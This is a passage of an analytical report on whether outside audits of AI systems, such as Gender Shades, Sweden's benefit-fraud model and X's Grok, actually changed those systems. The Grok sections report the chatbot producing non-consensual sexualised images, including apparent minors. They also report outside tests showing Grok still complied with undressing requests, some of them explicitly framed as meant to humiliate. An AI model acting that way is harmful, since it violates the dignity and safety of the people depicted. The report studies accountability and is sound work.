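If the error rate fell from 20% to 8% in the audited systems and from 20% to 15% in the others, the audit could account for 7 of the 12 percentage points. This assumes that the two groups would have improved at the same pace without the audit. But auditors tend to choose systems that are attracting complaints, which companies may already be working on. The Gujarat trial avoided this problem by assigning factories at random, but nobody seems to have run a similar trial with AI companies.

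Without a controlled trial, researchers have to rule out other causes of a change one at a time, which is hard in cases like OpenAI's security changes after the Hugging Face break-in.

### Gender Shades and its follow-up

The most careful measurement of an AI audit's effects dates from 2018 and concerns products that are now obsolete. In May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (maker of Face++) that classified faces as male or female. The test photographs showed members of parliament and were much better balanced by sex and skin tone than the usual collections. All three programs made the most mistakes on women with darker skin.

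Buolamwini and Gebru sent their paper to IBM, Microsoft and Megvii in December 2017, with the company names removed, and published the named results in February 2018 as *Gender Shades*. IBM released a new version of its program after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Megvii after 190.

Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the three products in August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They also tested products from Amazon and the small face-recognition company Kairos, neither of which the first audit had named. The gap in the table is a program's error rate for its worst group minus its error rate for its best group, in percentage points.

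| Company | In the first audit? | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5 | Not measured | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4 | Not measured | 8.7% |

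Error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points at the three audited companies. Error rates for lighter-skinned men, already near zero, barely changed. In August 2018, Amazon's program misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men, similar to the error rates of IBM's and Megvii's programs a year earlier.

These results do not give a causal estimate because nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017. If their programs had improved as much as the others, the improvement could not be credited to the audit. That is unlikely for Amazon. If its error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by even 17.7 points, the smallest drop among the audited companies, it would have started at about 49%, barely better than guessing. Kairos would have started at about 40%, which is poor but possible.

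The researchers picked Amazon for comparison because police were using its product and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit, so the choice was not random. Kairos is also a doubtful comparison because its response suggests that the audit of its rivals had already affected it. With three companies in one group and two in the other, a single unusual company could change the result.

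The best evidence for crediting the audit is that IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced new versions of their programs. They might have updated the programs eventually without it, but the audit at least influenced what they worked on and how soon.

IBM's announcement also shows why someone outside the company should do the second measurement. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini found 17.0%. IBM had counted only answers to which its program assigned at least 99% confidence.

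### What the face-analysis companies did next

Amazon was in the comparison group until January 2019, when it was publicly audited too. *Saving Face* (2020) found that Amazon's and Microsoft's products treated groups most equally when guessing sex, the task on which auditors had publicly tested both. Both companies had released new versions after the audit results came out. Amazon's improvement is further evidence that public audits had an effect, because it followed Amazon's own audit rather than its rivals'.

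The fixes were narrow, because the differences between groups were larger on the programs' other tasks. *Saving Face* suggests that outside audits may encourage companies to fix only the task that auditors have tested in public. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested how well 189 face-recognition algorithms could tell whether two photographs showed the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. A false match can lead police to the wrong suspect, a much more serious harm than misclassifying a woman as a man.

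IBM responded to the findings by assembling a more varied collection of faces, but it took the photographs from Flickr, and the people in them had not agreed to this use. An auditor who measured only error rates would have recorded an improvement and missed the lack of consent.

Company practice also changed, though it is harder to establish how much the audit contributed. Microsoft set up an AI ethics committee in March 2018, and IBM published principles on trust and transparency that May. In June 2020, IBM left the face-recognition market, Amazon suspended police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would withhold its product from police until Congress passed a law. These steps went far beyond a software update, but they came more than two years after *Gender Shades*, during nationwide protests over racial justice. The protests probably determined the timing, but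 the audits had given campaigners something specific to demand, and Buolamwini (2019) had cited both studies in testimony to the US House of Representatives.

### Sweden's benefit-fraud model

Two audits of the same Swedish model, six years apart, had different consequences. The Swedish Social Insurance Agency had been using machine learning to score benefit applicants since 2013 and investigating those with high scores. One model covered the allowance for parents who stay home with a sick child. In 2018, the inspectorate that oversees the agency concluded that the model, as designed, did not treat people equally. The agency rejected the analysis and kept the model. According to Lighthouse Reports (2024), the agency's data protection officer questioned the system's legality in 2020, but the agency kept using it.

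Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom, began asking for records in October 2021. The agency refused for three years, so the reporters asked the inspectorate for the data behind its 2018 report and got it. The data covered 6,129 people the agency had investigated in 2017. The agency had picked 1,047 of them at random, and the model had picked the rest. Because the model had not chosen the random group, the reporters could use it to estimate how often each kind of applicant made mistakes.

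Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* shows that women made no more mistakes than men in the random sample, but the model was over 1.5 times more likely to select them. Among people who had made no mistake, those with a foreign background were 2.4 times as likely to be under investigation as those with a Swedish background. On another measure, the model looked better, because the people with a foreign background whom it flagged were 1.2 times as likely to have made a mistake as the others it flagged. Women fared worse than men on both measures.

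The agency also had its own two-step fairness test. A group passed the first step if its share of the selected applicants was more than half but less than double its share of the random sample, and within 30 percentage points of it. So if women made up half of all applicants, they could make up almost 80% of those investigated and still pass this step. The model passed both steps when the reporters ran their data through the test. The agency didn't dispute the reporters' analysis, but argued that wrongly selecting some groups more often didn't disadvantage them because a human investigator made the final decision.

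Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* published the investigation in November 2024. Amnesty International called on the agency to stop using the system immediately, and a written question in the Riksdag, *Försäkringskassans användning av AI*, raised the findings with the responsible minister. The agency kept the model for about eight more months.

On 19 June 2025 Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened a case. In its letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), IMY gave the Lighthouse Reports article as a reason and asked the agency what data it used, on whom and for what purpose. The agency replied on 5 September that it had taken the model out of use a little over a month earlier.

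The documents establish that the nonprofit's investigation led to the regulator's involvement. The evidence that the regulator's involvement led to the withdrawal is mostly timing. The agency had kept the model despite years of criticism, but dropped it within weeks of receiving questions it was legally obliged to answer. The agency gave Computer Weekly other reasons, reported in *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. It said it had stopped using the model to assess the model's compliance with the EU's AI Act, and had no plans to resume because it now received absence records from employers.

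Both explanations are plausible, and neither rules out the regulator's influence. The new records might have made the model unnecessary anyway, while IMY's letter might have determined when the agency dropped it. A comparison with other countries could help. Amnesty published a critical investigation of Denmark's welfare agency in the same month, so researchers could track its models and those of agencies that nobody investigated. If the uninvestigated agencies also withdrew their models as the AI Act approached, Lighthouse Reports would deserve less credit.

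Withdrawing the model also ended the legal case. IMY's closing decision of 18 November, *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), does not rule on whether the model had been lawful, because the agency no longer used it. If IMY had found a breach, it could have issued a reprimand, ordered changes or imposed a fine. The agency therefore avoided a judgement on 12 years of scoring, and other authorities got no precedent. The decision covers only one benefit, although the agency had other models, and offers nothing to parents whom the agency had wrongly investigated. By contrast, Verma and colleagues report that outside audits of an algorithm for checking Dutch students' grants led to recourse for the students.

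### Grok's sexualised images

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users' posts on the social network X through its own account. In late December 2025, X let users ask Grok to edit photographs that other people had posted. Many asked it to undress the people pictured.

AI Forensics collected 20,000 of the Grok account's images from the week ending 1 January 2026. *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), published on 5 January, reported that 53% showed people in minimal clothing. An AI model classified 2% of the images as showing someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. The Center for Countering Digital Hate later examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. It estimated that about 3 million were sexualised, including 23,000 of children, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok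 generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026).

The second estimate, 23,000 images, is scaled up from about 100 in the sample, so chance alone could put the true number roughly a fifth higher or lower, before allowing for mistakes in judging age. Even the lower end of that range would be an appalling number for 11 days. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images, which makes the estimate sound like a minimum.

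Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. Within three days, X told Ofcom that new measures would stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people, according to Ofcom (2026). The European Commission followed with its own investigation on 26 January (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

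#### A fix in one place

AI Forensics repeated its count on 13 and 14 January and found that the share of images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to below 10% (*AI-Generated Image Abuse*, 2026). This is one of the few recent cases with before-and-after measurements by the same auditor.

The drop is too large to dismiss, but it doesn't measure the effect of X's safeguards alone. The first count was made at the height of a craze, and some users may have lost interest or feared prosecution. X had also said it was limiting image editing to paying customers from 9 January, though people without subscriptions could still edit images. *Grok'd*, an analysis of separate data from X by the Centre for Information Resilience, also suggests that basic safeguards can reduce the abuse.

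It is even harder to credit AI Forensics in particular. Ofcom's case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, attributes the investigation to "widespread reports", and victims, journalists and politicians were all complaining in the same fortnight. It is much easier to credit all these critics together, because X had only just launched the feature and would have had little reason to restrict it so soon if nobody had objected.

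The fix covered the Grok account on X but not Grok's own app and website, where AI Forensics found that users could produce far more explicit images. *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes how nine Reuters journalists tested the chatbot with photographs of themselves. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok fulfilled 45 of their 55 requests, according to dev.ua. In 17 cases it did so after the journalists said they would use the images to humiliate the person shown. The two tests covered almost the same days, so whether an auditor judged the fix a success would have depended on whether they tested the X account or the chatbot.

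British law had a similar gap. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom determined on 3 February that xAI, which built the chatbot, was outside its jurisdiction in the case, so the regulator could pursue only the social network.

#### A court order based on a nonprofit's tests

Offlimits, a Dutch centre that helps victims of online abuse, decided that the regulators were moving too slowly (Jahangir, 2026, *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content*). In February it sued X and xAI in Amsterdam. The companies replied that they had already installed filters, but Offlimits submitted screenshots showing that Grok could still produce sexualised images from a photograph of a real person.

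On 26 March the court ruled for Offlimits. Golunova (2026) explains in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* that the companies had failed to show that their safeguards worked. According to The Record, the judge accepted that X had made some effort, but the screenshots cast enough doubt on the results. The court banned the companies from undressing Dutch residents in images without their explicit consent and from producing child abuse material in the Netherlands. It also barred X from offering Grok on the platform while people could still misuse it in this way. The penalty is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million.

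Of these cases, this one has the clearest link between a nonprofit's test and a legal act, because the court relied on the test in its reasoning. The companies had claimed that their filters prevented the abuse, and Offlimits undermined that claim with a few counterexamples. It didn't need a random sample or an estimate of how often the filters failed. Once the court had found a real doubt, the companies had to prove that the safeguards were effective.

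Offlimits (2026) argues that the order applies worldwide in practice, because Grok does not check where the person in a photograph lives. It is less certain whether the order has stopped the abuse. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June the magazine *Wired* found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still available on Grok's website. This shows that xAI had not removed all such images from its own site five months after it promised restrictions. It doesn't prove that xAI broke the Dutch order, since the people shown may not live in the Netherlands and the images may be older than the ruling.

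#### Regulators still at work

Ofcom ran tests in February and March using accounts and devices it controlled. It later found that some people could still see pornography on X without verifying their age, and X changed its systems to block this. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Ofcom then dropped age checks from the main investigation but continued to monitor them. In October, Ofcom began to decide whether X had broken its duties on illegal content. Ofcom must issue a provisional decision and let X respond before it can rule against the company, so the case could take several more months.

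The Commission's case was also still open in early December, and Vergnolle regards it as a test of whether the Digital Services Act works at all. None of the three yearly risk reports X had filed under the Act assessed Grok, and one rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". An auditor who only checked those reports against X's own list of risks would have missed the chatbot.

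European lawmakers responded by banning AI tools that digitally undress people, and the ban took effect that same week. It is a clear legal outcome of the scandal, though not of any particular audit. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed the ban when regulators had yet to enforce existing rules.

### How typical these cases are

Audits that led to no changes are easy to overlook. Companies don't announce that they ignored a report, and journalists rarely write about systems that haven't changed. The Swedish inspectorate's 2018 audit is widely known only because reporters later asked for its data. Eticas Foundation itself chose the six investigations presented in its guide.

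Few systematic studies correct for this. Birhane and colleagues examined in 2024 whether audits lead to accountability, and *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) studied how organisations come to abandon algorithms. Studying abandoned algorithms can show how campaigns succeed, but not how often they fail. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have followed a broad sample of audits to find out what happened to the audited systems. The research on New York City's hiring law comes closest in scale, but it mostly measured whether employers published audits, not whether they changed their tools.

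In a useful study, researchers would list the audits to follow before anyone knew their results. They would record what each auditor asked for and check the system again after a year or two, along with similar systems that had not been audited. They would also count partial fixes separately. Otherwise, the partial fix to Grok in January 2026 could be counted as either a success or a failure.

### What distinguished the effective audits

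There are too few cases, none chosen at random, to determine how much each condition contributed. Comparisons within the cases are still informative, especially where the same finding had different effects at different times.

Every audit described here named its target, including the Swedish audit that failed, so naming a target is not enough to bring about change. *Gender Shades* named three competitors at once, which Raji and Buolamwini suggest gave each company a reason to improve before its rivals did. METR's Frontier Risk Report avoided comparisons, so it lacked that source of pressure.

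Repeatable tests were most useful after a company announced a fix, when they exposed the limits of IBM's update and of Grok's filters. In Sweden, the agency refused to release newer data, so outsiders could not have checked any claim that it had improved the model. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) found that the code X published left out the ranking models, Grok's annotations and the settings in use. The auditors could therefore establish that certain mechanisms existed but not whether X was using them. They acknowledge that the audit was possible only because X chose to publish the code, and that only X can act on the findings.

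X responded to press attention within days, but the Swedish agency withstood months of it. A public agency with a legal monopoly on benefits has less to fear from bad press than a consumer company, which has to worry about advertisers and investors. When SpaceX, which owns xAI, prepared to sell shares to the public, it estimated Grok's legal risks at more than €460 million, according to Clubic.

Existing laws helped only when someone used them. European data protection rules had applied to the Swedish model for about seven years before IMY asked about it. In the Netherlands, Offlimits could go to court itself instead of waiting for a regulator. New York City had a law specifically for hiring tools, but with little enforcement, few employers published an audit.

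Audits also had more effect when the owner could manage without the system. Outside researchers and Twitter's own team both confirmed that its image-cropping algorithm favoured white faces. Verma and colleagues report that Twitter stopped using it for most previews and showed the whole picture instead. The Swedish agency could use the employers' records instead of its system. X had more to lose, because image editing was a new feature it could sell to subscribers.

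*Gender Shades* may have worked without a law requiring equal error rates because the buyers were software developers, who could switch from IBM to Microsoft if a test showed that Microsoft's program was better. A parent with a sick child, by contrast, has only one agency to apply to. AI Forensics found that 95% of the posts on X that mentioned Grok were replies to other people's posts, so many of the people in the edited photographs had never asked Grok for anything. They could not put pressure on xAI by cancelling a subscription and had to rely on a regulator or a court.
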